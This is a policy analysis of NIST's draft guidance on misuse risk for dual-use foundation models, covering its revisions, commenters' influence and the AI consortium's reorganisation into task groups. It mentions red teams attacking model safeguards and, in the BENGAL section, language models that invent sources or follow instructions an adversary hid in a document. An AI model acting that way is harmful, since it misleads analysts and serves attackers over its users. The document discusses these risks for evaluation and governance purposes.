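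| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Manage the risks of model theft | Secure the model against outsiders and insiders |
| 4. Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | Measure the risk of misuse | Test the model's abilities and have red teams attack its safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and decide how to release the model |
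| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Watch for misuse, handle incidents and protect people who report problems |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Publish regular reports and share information about incidents |

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) divides these objectives into 20 practices. Each practice comes with recommendations and with examples of records that could show what the developer did. A developer may use other methods but should explain why they work at least as well.

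Work on the first objective starts before training. There is no model to test yet, so the developer checks how people have misused "proxy models", which are models already in use that have similar abilities. Later the developer runs cheap automated tests on the real model. If those suggest a risk or are inconclusive, the developer runs more expensive and more realistic tests.

Red teams then try to get past the safeguards. They should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If a real attacker would have more time or expertise, the developer can compensate by giving the red team extra access or an easier task. A red team's failure is reassuring only if its task was at least as easy as causing the real harm.

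The institute does not say how much risk is acceptable. Each developer judges the remaining risk against its own tolerance, ideally leaving a margin because attackers will keep finding new methods after release. SIIA (2024) objected that this standard is subjective and that people would still expect developers to reduce the risk to zero. It also pointed out that lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, as in Colorado's AI act, so a voluntary practice could become compulsory before anyone knows how to carry it out.

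### How marginal risk works

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. To estimate it, a developer works out the current level of harm, called the baseline, and then how much the model would raise that level.

Suppose 100 fraudsters each send 100 scam messages a month. One message in 100 succeeds, and each victim loses $1,000. The baseline is therefore 100 victims and $100,000 in losses a month.

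In its appendix on cyber misuse, the institute describes three ways in which a model could increase such harm. It could let each attacker do more (automation), make each attempt more likely to succeed (attainment), or let more people attempt it (accessibility). The table adds these effects one at a time:

| Situation | Fraudsters | Messages each | Success rate | Monthly losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
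| Baseline | 100 | 100 | 1% | $100,000 |
| The model writes the messages | 100 | 125 | 1% | $125,000 |
| The messages are also more convincing | 100 | 125 | 1.2% | $150,000 |
| More people can also run scams | 110 | 125 | 1.2% | $165,000 |

The figure of 125 messages is based on the assumption that writing took 20 per cent of a fraudster's time. If the model does all the writing, the same work takes 80 per cent as long, so the fraudster can send 25 per cent more messages (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The institute uses the same percentages in an example of its own. With all three effects included, the model's marginal risk is $65,000 a month.

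The answer depends heavily on the baseline. If a free chatbot already saves fraudsters the same amount of writing time, losses without the new model are $125,000, and the new model's marginal risk falls to $40,000. If banks also blocked half of all the fraudulent payments, with or without the new model, that risk would halve to $20,000.

The institute warns that additional targets may be harder to attack than the first ones, while cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood. For example, if a model raised the yearly chance of a $1 billion fraud from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent, its marginal risk would be $500,000 a year.

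The main argument for this approach is that it avoids restricting a model for abilities that criminals can easily get elsewhere. But it can hide a gradual rise in risk, because the baseline includes earlier models. If five models in a row each raised fraud losses by 10 per cent, every developer could report a modest marginal risk, yet losses would have risen by 61 per cent. The institute tells developers to update their estimates as conditions change, but does not suggest a fixed baseline that would show the total increase.

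### What changed between the drafts

The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) already asked developers to compare a model with the other tools available to an attacker, but it did not use the term "marginal risk". In the second draft, the institute named the idea and applied it to the guidance as a whole, which was more a change of emphasis than a new principle.

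The additions on measurement are more substantial. A new appendix sorts tests by setting (from written questions to laboratory work), by grading method, and by how closely they resemble the misuse in question. For fraud, the closest measure would be tracking real scams that use the model. A less direct test might cover only one step, such as writing a convincing message. A model that fails at a task much easier than the real crime probably cannot carry out the crime either, but if it succeeds, the developer learns much less and needs a harder test.

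Two other appendices apply the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. Together they fill 28 pages, more than the main text. The chemical and biological appendix covers types of attackers, the obstacles they face, ways to test whether a model reduces those obstacles, and stricter access controls for riskier abilities. It advises developers to work with government specialists, who know more about real threats. The cyber appendix addresses the problem that attackers and defenders often need the same help. For example, a developer could give trusted defenders early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. The institute notes, however, that many organisations are slow to fix flaws and that some old systems can no longer be fixed.

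The institute also made the guidance easier for developers of open models to follow. These developers let anyone download the weights, so they cannot withdraw a model or watch how people use it. In the first draft, the institute advised developers to increase access to a model "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". In the second, it advised them to base these decisions on the safeguards available and how well they work. It also added "if necessary" to the objective on protecting the model from unauthorised access, and suggested that open developers work with the platforms that host their models. It still warned that releasing weights is very hard to reverse.

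Finally, the second draft has a new section on organisations and people other than the original developer. In the first draft, the institute had acknowledged that they mattered but said they were not its focus. It now gives short advice for eight groups:

- companies that provide computing power
- platforms that host models
- developers who adapt models or build them into products
- app stores and other distribution platforms
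- outside evaluators and auditors
- academics and other independent researchers
- government agencies
- users and the public

*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the second draft, lists all these additions as key updates but leaves out several changes that made the guidance less demanding. The first draft told developers to define a level of unacceptable risk for each threat, while the second mentions only their general risk tolerance. The first draft also said that a developer who could not manage a model's risks could modify, delay or cancel its release, and the institute removed "cancel". It also removed advice to share information with independent recipients who could publicly disclose failures in a company's risk management. That last deletion is a loss, because the people best placed to notice such failures may otherwise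 not be free to report them.

### Where the changes came from

In its announcement, NIST credits feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society during the first comment period, but does not mention the consortium. That period ran until 9 September 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The second draft has no acknowledgements and lists only the institute as author. The missing credit is therefore weaker evidence that the consortium did not contribute than it is in the generative AI profile, where NIST thanked the public working group by name but not the consortium.

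Several commenters published their requests. Besides SIIA and the GovAI researchers, they include the think tank IAPS, in IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*. Another think tank sent the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), and the nonprofit MIRI sent MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The table compares some of their requests with the second draft:

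| Commenter | Request | Second draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA | Use a marginal risk framework | Applies the guidance to marginal risk | Adopted |
| SIIA | Cover everyone involved in supplying and using AI | Has a section on eight other groups | Adopted |
| SIIA | Label practices "aspirational" if no technical guidance exists for them | Warns that some objectives may not be fully achievable, but has no labels | Partly adopted |
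| SIIA | Account for differences in architecture, training libraries and other features | Mainly distinguishes models by how people can access them | Partly adopted |
| Schuett and colleagues | Recommend physical security as well as cybersecurity | Tells developers to plan for physical security | Adopted |
| Schuett and colleagues | Align the guidance with international safety commitments | Suggests aligning transparency reports with them | Partly adopted |
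| Schuett and colleagues | Let developers use thresholds based on a model's capabilities | Drops thresholds, but asks developers to match safeguards to capabilities | Partly adopted |
| Schuett and colleagues | Adapt monitoring to AI agents, which pursue goals with little instruction | Has no such advice on monitoring | Not adopted |
| IAPS | Reorganise the objectives around a model's life cycle | Keeps the order but adds a diagram of the life cycle | Partly adopted |
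| IAPS | Separate collecting information about misuse from responding to it | Keeps both in one objective | Not adopted |
| Center for Data Innovation | Address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents | Does not discuss it | Not adopted |
| Center for Data Innovation | Include a way to report misuse after release | Extends internal reporting channels to the public | Largely adopted |
| MIRI | Prepare future guidance on accidents and misalignment | Leaves accidental harm out of scope | Not adopted |

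The most specific match between the GovAI comment and the second draft is on physical security. The GovAI researchers noted that the Group of Seven's code of conduct for AI developers includes physical controls, and suggested that the guidance mention them too. The first draft had no such recommendation. The second draft mentions physical security in its advice on planning and in its advice for companies that provide computing power. The researchers also cited the code and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the institute added both to its advice on transparency reports. Other commenters may have made the same suggestions, but the GovAI comment is a plausible source of the changes.

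The institute adopted only part of the GovAI researchers' advice on thresholds. The researchers did not want developers to decide on a release by comparing an estimate of risk with a fixed limit, because the limit could also be a level of capability that requires certain safeguards. For example, a company might decide not to sell a model that can run a complete scam unaided until it verifies its customers. The institute dropped the limits on risk and asked developers to match safeguards to capabilities, which follows much of the researchers' reasoning but does not commit a developer to act at a particular level of capability. The researchers also wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The institute asks for evidence that safeguards are adequate but does not require the full argument.

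SIIA's requests on marginal risk and the supply chain match two of the biggest changes, but neither idea was SIIA's alone. SIIA took its language on marginal risk from a report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which, like the institute, is part of the Commerce Department. The institute cites the same report where it introduces marginal risk in the second draft, so it could have taken the idea directly from there. On the supply chain, the GovAI researchers had also asked for advice on downstream developers and computing providers.

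The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says it sent a detailed response in September 2024 and that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations", but does not name them in that statement. The changes for open models are the most likely candidates given the group's purpose, although SIIA and the telecommunications agency had also argued for open models. The claim is some evidence that the alliance got much of what it wanted, but not that its comment was the reason.

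The two long appendices on specific dangers may have had a different origin from the main text. A notice in the Federal Register's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025) describes the second draft as including changes based on public comment "as well as two new appendices", which suggests that the appendices were added separately from those changes. Both have notes saying that their section numbers may not match those in the main text, so different people may have written them, or the same people at a different time.

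There were at least three possible sources for them besides the comments:

- In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum telling the institute to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of these models.
- The institute had also tested new models with its British counterpart, and it cites those tests in the chemical and biological appendix.
- At the December plenary, consortium members had presented on chemical and biological misuse, including threat modelling and evaluation methods, both of which the appendix covers at length.

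Only the last possibility involves the consortium. The timing is some evidence for it, since the plenary took place about six weeks before the second draft came out. Members could have contributed to the appendix before presenting, or they could have been discussing ideas that institute staff had already developed. Outsiders can't tell which without the presentations or earlier versions of the appendix.

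At least three of the organisations connected with the comments belonged to the consortium: SIIA, GovAI and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). CDT commented in September, jointly with the research institute Data & Society (CDT and Data & Society, 2024). The GovAI researchers again stated that their views were their own. A match with any of these comments is still evidence only of influence through the public comment process.

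### The request to involve Task Force 5.1

In its letter of 9 September 2024, the last day for comments, SIIA wrote that the draft needed more input before it was ready to be finalised. Its first recommendation was that NIST "engage closely with Consortium Task Force 5.1" to develop the approach and add detail.

The GovAI comment helps to identify this unit. It describes one of its writers, Jonas Schuett, as a member of Working Group 5, the consortium's safety and security group, and of its Task Force 5.1. The group therefore had at least one smaller unit by September 2024, and SIIA considered that unit the right one to work on misuse risk. This is better evidence than the match between the group's name and the guidance's subject, because it comes from an organisation inside the consortium.

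In a blog post about the idea, Abbate and Lekas of SIIA's staff said the task force should work with the institute on the public feedback, and the consortium should "develop, red-team, and fine tune the draft". They argued that getting the guidance right was more important than finishing it quickly.

The request suggests that the task force had not played a large part in the first draft. SIIA would have had little reason to make close engagement its first recommendation if the task force's members had already worked through the text with NIST. The GovAI comment also suggests this, because Schuett and colleagues raised basic questions about which models the guidance covered and how developers should set limits. A task force that had reviewed the draft in detail would probably have discussed both before publication.

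But the groups may still have had a part, despite the request. SIIA asked for "further input", and Abbate and Lekas for "additional input", and both phrases allow for some earlier contribution. SIIA may not have known what other members had told NIST, especially in the red-teaming group, whose subject the guidance also covers. NIST staff could have used ideas from consortium discussions without showing anyone the text. Schuett may have raised the same points in the task force and repeated them in public because NIST had not accepted them.

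SIIA, which represents nearly 400 companies, also had an interest in the answer, because a place in the revision would have given it more influence than one comment among many. NIST had good reasons to agree, since a task force could have discussed technical problems at length and tested whether the practices worked. But outsiders would have found it harder to follow who had asked for what.

It is unknown whether NIST accepted the request. The institute had 18 weeks between the end of the comment period and the second draft, enough time to consult a small group, but when it announced the result, it credited only the people who had sent comments. NIST could easily have mentioned the task force, and doing so would have answered a public request from one of the consortium's own members. The omission makes close involvement less likely, though the task force may have advised NIST informally.

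### The second round of comments and the guidance's status

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and gave the public until 15 March to comment. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 later in January, but NIST was still inviting comments when it updated its announcement on 4 February. The institute had also based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act, which the president could not revoke by order.

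NIST does not seem to have published a final version or withdrawn the draft since then. In March 2026, Werner updated *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), an article on the first draft, to note that the guidance was still an active project as of 14 August 2025. The note comes from a company's news page and does not establish what NIST planned in 2026.

The guidance is therefore best treated as an unfinished draft. Developers can use the January 2025 version, but they cannot assume that NIST would recommend the same practices today. Models have also changed considerably since then. One of the clearest gaps is the lack of the advice on monitoring AI agents that the GovAI researchers wanted.

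## From five working groups to six task groups, 2025 to 2026

In December 2024 NIST described the consortium as "hard at work" on the subjects of its five working groups. It then said almost nothing about the consortium's activities for well over a year. When the consortium reappeared in May 2026, it had a new name and six task groups, most with narrower jobs than the old groups. NIST has explained what the new groups are for but has limited what members may say about them.

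### The consortium in 2025

President Trump's administration prioritized AI innovation and adoption. The institute was renamed in 2025. By November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to the White House.

NIST revised the members' agreement early in 2025. Citing a report in Wired, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) says that NIST had told the institute's research partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". NIST had also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce.

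Smith, who leads a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that researchers can measure bias. In one study, Smith and colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Its answers to the other varieties were 9 per cent worse on comprehension and 25 per cent worse on demeaning content than its answers to standard American and British English. A tester who looked only at average performance could miss such gaps, which is a good reason to keep fairness specialists in a consortium devoted to measurement, whatever one thinks of the politics.

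Smith's account of the agreement is second-hand, but the current requirements are consistent with it. On its page for new applicants, NIST asks for expertise in measurement, governance, security, testing, interpretability, economics and psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits and abilities), among other subjects, and the list includes none of the three removed terms.

It is less clear whether the 2025 revision also removed the authentication of digital content, one of the consortium's founding tasks and a main concern of the synthetic content group. Smith does not mention it. If NIST did drop the subject, it had restored it by May 2026. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of that month's formal notice, lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among the consortium's focus areas.

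There were a few other signs of activity around the consortium in 2025. In March, NIST announced its project to write zero drafts for private standards bodies. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended using the consortium to work with industry on a new measurement science for AI. On 19 December, NIST created the web page that now takes applications, so it probably began preparing the relaunch about five months before announcing it.

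None of this shows that a working group met or finished anything. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called the relaunch the first news of the consortium "in some time" and said NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too strong, since NIST had published its short account of the December 2024 plenary, but it is fair for 2025.

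In its formal notice of 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) called the consortium's research "ongoing", but two months later, in answers to members' questions, it said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The later wording suggests that much of the work had slowed or stopped. NIST has not said when, and some members may have kept working in private.

### The six task groups

NIST said the renamed consortium would continue some of its earlier work while concentrating on AI measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST also wants the consortium to help build an "AI evaluation ecosystem" and promote American AI technology. MeriTalk, a trade publication, pointed out that the consortium dropped "safety" from its name almost a year after the institute did.

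The last column of the table lists the old working groups closest in subject to each task group. These matches are inferred, because NIST has not published such a comparison.

| Task group | Job | Closest working group of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) zero draft | Provide tools for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | Capability evaluations |
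| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Support a tool kit for NIST's ARIA testing programme | Capability evaluations, and partly risk management |
| AI evaluation and measurement methods | Identify and prioritise gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation | Capability evaluations |
| Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations (BENGAL) | Study misinformation, information leaks, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | Risk management, and partly red-teaming and safety and security |
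| AI documentation cards | Provide templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests | Risk management |
| Chemical and biological security | Share ways to measure and evaluate AI in this field | Probably capability evaluations |

Evaluation, the subject of one working group in 2024, is now the main concern of four of the six task groups. The change suits an agency whose main expertise is measurement. Several groups also now have a more specific task than "capability evaluations", so it should be easier to tell whether they have finished.

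The TEVV group's description combines two checks. In engineering, verification usually means checking a system against its design requirements, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. A program that summarises patient records might meet a requirement for 98 per cent accuracy on typed English notes and still be unsuitable for a clinic whose doctors write by hand. A standard that covered only verification would not address that problem.

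The annotation group will support ARIA's tests of AI in realistic use. Annotation usually means labelling material, such as marking which of a chatbot's answers contain dangerous advice, so that evaluators can count and compare it. NIST has not described the tool kit in detail, but any such tool has to deal with labels that look more reliable than they are. If two people each flag 10 of 100 conversations at random, they will agree on 82 of them on average, because both will leave 81 unflagged and both will flag one. Evaluators therefore have to compare the agreement they find with what chance would produce.

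Two people can consistently apply a category that does not capture the risk, so even perfect agreement would not make the labels valid. Participants in the 2024 ARIA red-teaming exercise reportedly found some categories in the generative AI profile too vague to be useful. The annotation group could address this by giving evaluators clearer definitions and examples.

The evaluation methods group seems to have the broadest job. NIST wants it to draw on organisations of different types and sectors, and to decide which open questions matter most. At the 2024 plenary, members presented on how to improve the science of evaluation, at least for chemistry and biology. The group can start from those presentations if NIST kept them.

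In the more specialised BENGAL group, NIST will work with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, so that analysts can use language models with confidence. Analysts have to worry about models that invent sources, reveal secret material or follow instructions that an adversary has hidden in a document. The group's name includes "bias", but discrimination is not on NIST's short list of problems it will study.

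NIST describes only the chemical and biological group as a restart, but the other five may also continue earlier work. The documentation group, for example, could use what members learned from the voluntary reporting template, which was also meant to help organisations describe their AI work in a common form.

No task group is named for synthetic content or red-teaming. BENGAL comes close to both, since synthetic media can spread misinformation and red-teaming is a common way to test how vulnerable a system is to attack. But the old groups' work went beyond misinformation and vulnerability to attack. For example, a group studying false statements by language models might not work on watermarks for photographs.

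PolicyRisk lists 13 focus areas for the consortium, including health care, agriculture, cybersecurity, monitoring after deployment and content authentication. Only two, chemical and biological work and evaluation methods, have an obvious task group of their own, which makes the consortium's plans harder to interpret. NIST may intend to add groups, or to let existing ones take up several areas. Content authentication seems to be within the consortium's scope without being any named group's main job.

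There may also be groups the public doesn't hear about. According to PolicyRisk, NIST can set up separate groups for national security research and choose their members at its sole discretion. NIST planned to set the requirements for classified or national security work after the launch.

The wording has changed again since May. By October NIST was inviting applicants to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence", a term researchers normally reserve for AI far more capable than people. The consortium is probably still working on the same kind of system. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains, in connection with a White House agreement, that President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

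### How a zero draft becomes a standard

A zero draft is meant to give private standards bodies a nearly complete text to work from, so they can finish a standard sooner. NIST also hopes more people will contribute than usually take part in standards committees. The first public example is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which NIST published in July 2026 as NIST AI 300-1. Dunietz also co-wrote the synthetic content report.

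The draft has to pass through several stages:

1. NIST chooses a topic on which there is already enough research, taking account of suggestions from outside.
2. NIST staff collect input and publish an initial draft for comment.
3. They revise it and publish a complete version.
4. NIST submits that version to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work.
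5. INCITS/AI can propose it to SC 42, the AI subcommittee run jointly by two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC.
6. If SC 42 accepts the proposal, its members negotiate the final standard by consensus.

NIST does not expect to maintain the text after handing it over. It plans to contribute heavily to the international negotiations, but as one participant among many. The committee could therefore drop suggestions that NIST accepted or revive ones that it rejected.

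Amironesei and Dunietz discuss the documentation that organisations publish about their datasets and models. They begin with what it can affect, including staff time, customers' trust, privacy and the risk of attack. Writing the documentation can have effects even if it is never published. For example, staff who compile information about a dataset may notice that the data still identifies people and fix the problem. Publishing detailed test results can help customers judge whether a model is suitable, but it can also help attackers find the model's weaknesses.

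The recommendations follow from these effects, and some recommendations conflict. Documentation should be detailed enough to be useful but leave out trade secrets and private data. It should also be kept current, although longer documents take more work to update. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to record information throughout development, since staff may otherwise have to reconstruct old decisions just before release. They also suggest appointing a "documentarian" to coordinate the work, while leaving the technical details to the people who know them.

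#### The model template

The draft has one template for datasets and another for models. Each consists of fields for particular facts, and a field can contain subfields. An organisation can add requirements through a "profile", and the draft includes a default profile for each template.

For example, a company that publishes a translation model could describe the model's intended use and evaluation results under separate headings, in a form that both people and software can read. A buyer could then search for translation models and compare their evaluation results.

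The template is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to conform to the standard must meet the requirements marked "shall", which include completing every required field. It can claim conformity without following the recommendations marked "should".

In this template, a "model" means only the architecture and the trained parameters, not a separate filter that blocks harmful answers. If the translation company added such a filter, it could complete the template without mentioning the filter, and a reader might misjudge how the finished product behaves. This gap is important for models offered as a service, whose safeguards consortium members discussed at the 2024 plenary.

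NIST explains that methods for documenting whole systems are less mature, and that it found no principled way to include some extra components but not others. It asked reviewers for suggestions. The documentation cards group has a broader scope than the draft. NIST wants it to produce templates for systems and tests as well as datasets and models, so it could eventually cover the filter.

#### Comments and credit

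Anyone could comment on the draft by email until 16 September 2026. NIST accepted letters, lists and marked-up copies, offered an optional form, and especially welcomed replacement wording. It asked people who used AI assistants to say so. All submissions become part of the public record and may be disclosed.

Suggested replacement wording makes a contributor's influence easier to trace, and NIST said it may also acknowledge significant contributions. Organisations could instead host listening sessions and give NIST their views orally, but outsiders would then have little to compare unless someone published notes.

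NIST says in the foreword that it chose the topic because of "community input" and that many people, especially in industry, saw benefits in standard documentation. Neither the foreword nor the instructions to reviewers mention the consortium, although one of the consortium's six task groups has almost the same subject.

The timing may explain this. The draft came out in July, the month before NIST expected the consortium to resume work in earnest. Even a group that started on 1 August would have had less than seven weeks before comments closed. Members may have contributed earlier as individual organisations. The final version could still credit the group.

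### What members may say in public

The amended agreement allows members only one public statement, which has no space for them to name their task group or describe its work. NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against members who say more. Members may share news about the consortium on social media if NIST published it first.

Opinion articles are a partial exception. A member sends its draft to the consortium's staff, who arrange a review with NIST's public affairs office. A member could say more with permission, but readers would not know what NIST had asked it to remove. NIST does not say how long clearance takes or why it might refuse a draft.

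NIST has legitimate reasons for some control over members' public statements. A company could use its membership to suggest that the government had approved its products, and careless statements could reveal another member's confidential information. The approved text on endorsements deals with the first problem, and a rule against disclosing protected information would deal with the second. NIST doesn't need to stop members from saying which task group they joined to solve either problem.

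If NIST had enforced this rule in 2024, outsiders might never have learned which working groups Booz Allen planned to join, or that Task Force 5.1 existed.

It is unclear how the limit applies to comments that members send to NIST on a draft. NIST often publishes such comments, so a reference to a task group could become public. NIST's explanation of the rule does not exempt them, but NIST may not have meant to restrict formal advice to the government. A cautious member would probably not mention the consortium. Readers could still see what the member wanted, but not whether a task group had discussed the same idea.

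Inside the consortium, by contrast, the records should be fairly good. New participants must wait until NIST has amended their employer's agreement to add them. NIST also promises members a complete list of activities, with the goals and outcomes of each. If NIST published that list, outsiders could at least see which task group had worked on which document. For now, only members can see it, and they may not describe it publicly without permission.

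### Membership and activity since August 2026

The consortium appears to have fewer members than NIST still says it does. In May NIST said the consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST's member list, updated on 20 October, has 190 entries, a few of them for different parts of the same university. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are still listed, as are SIIA, GovAI and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The list no longer includes Booz Allen, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society or the auditing firm BABL AI.

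Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign the amended agreement, which NIST sent only to those whose original agreements were still active. An organisation may therefore be missing from the member list because it let its agreement lapse, declined the new terms or had not yet finished the paperwork. NIST has not said which reason applies to which organisation, so a missing name does not show that an organisation objected to the changes.

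NIST plans to review new applications about twice a year, and foreign organisations can join. Little seems to have been made public since August apart from the updated member list and application page. As of early December 2026, none of the six task groups appears to have published a paper, a draft or an account of a meeting.
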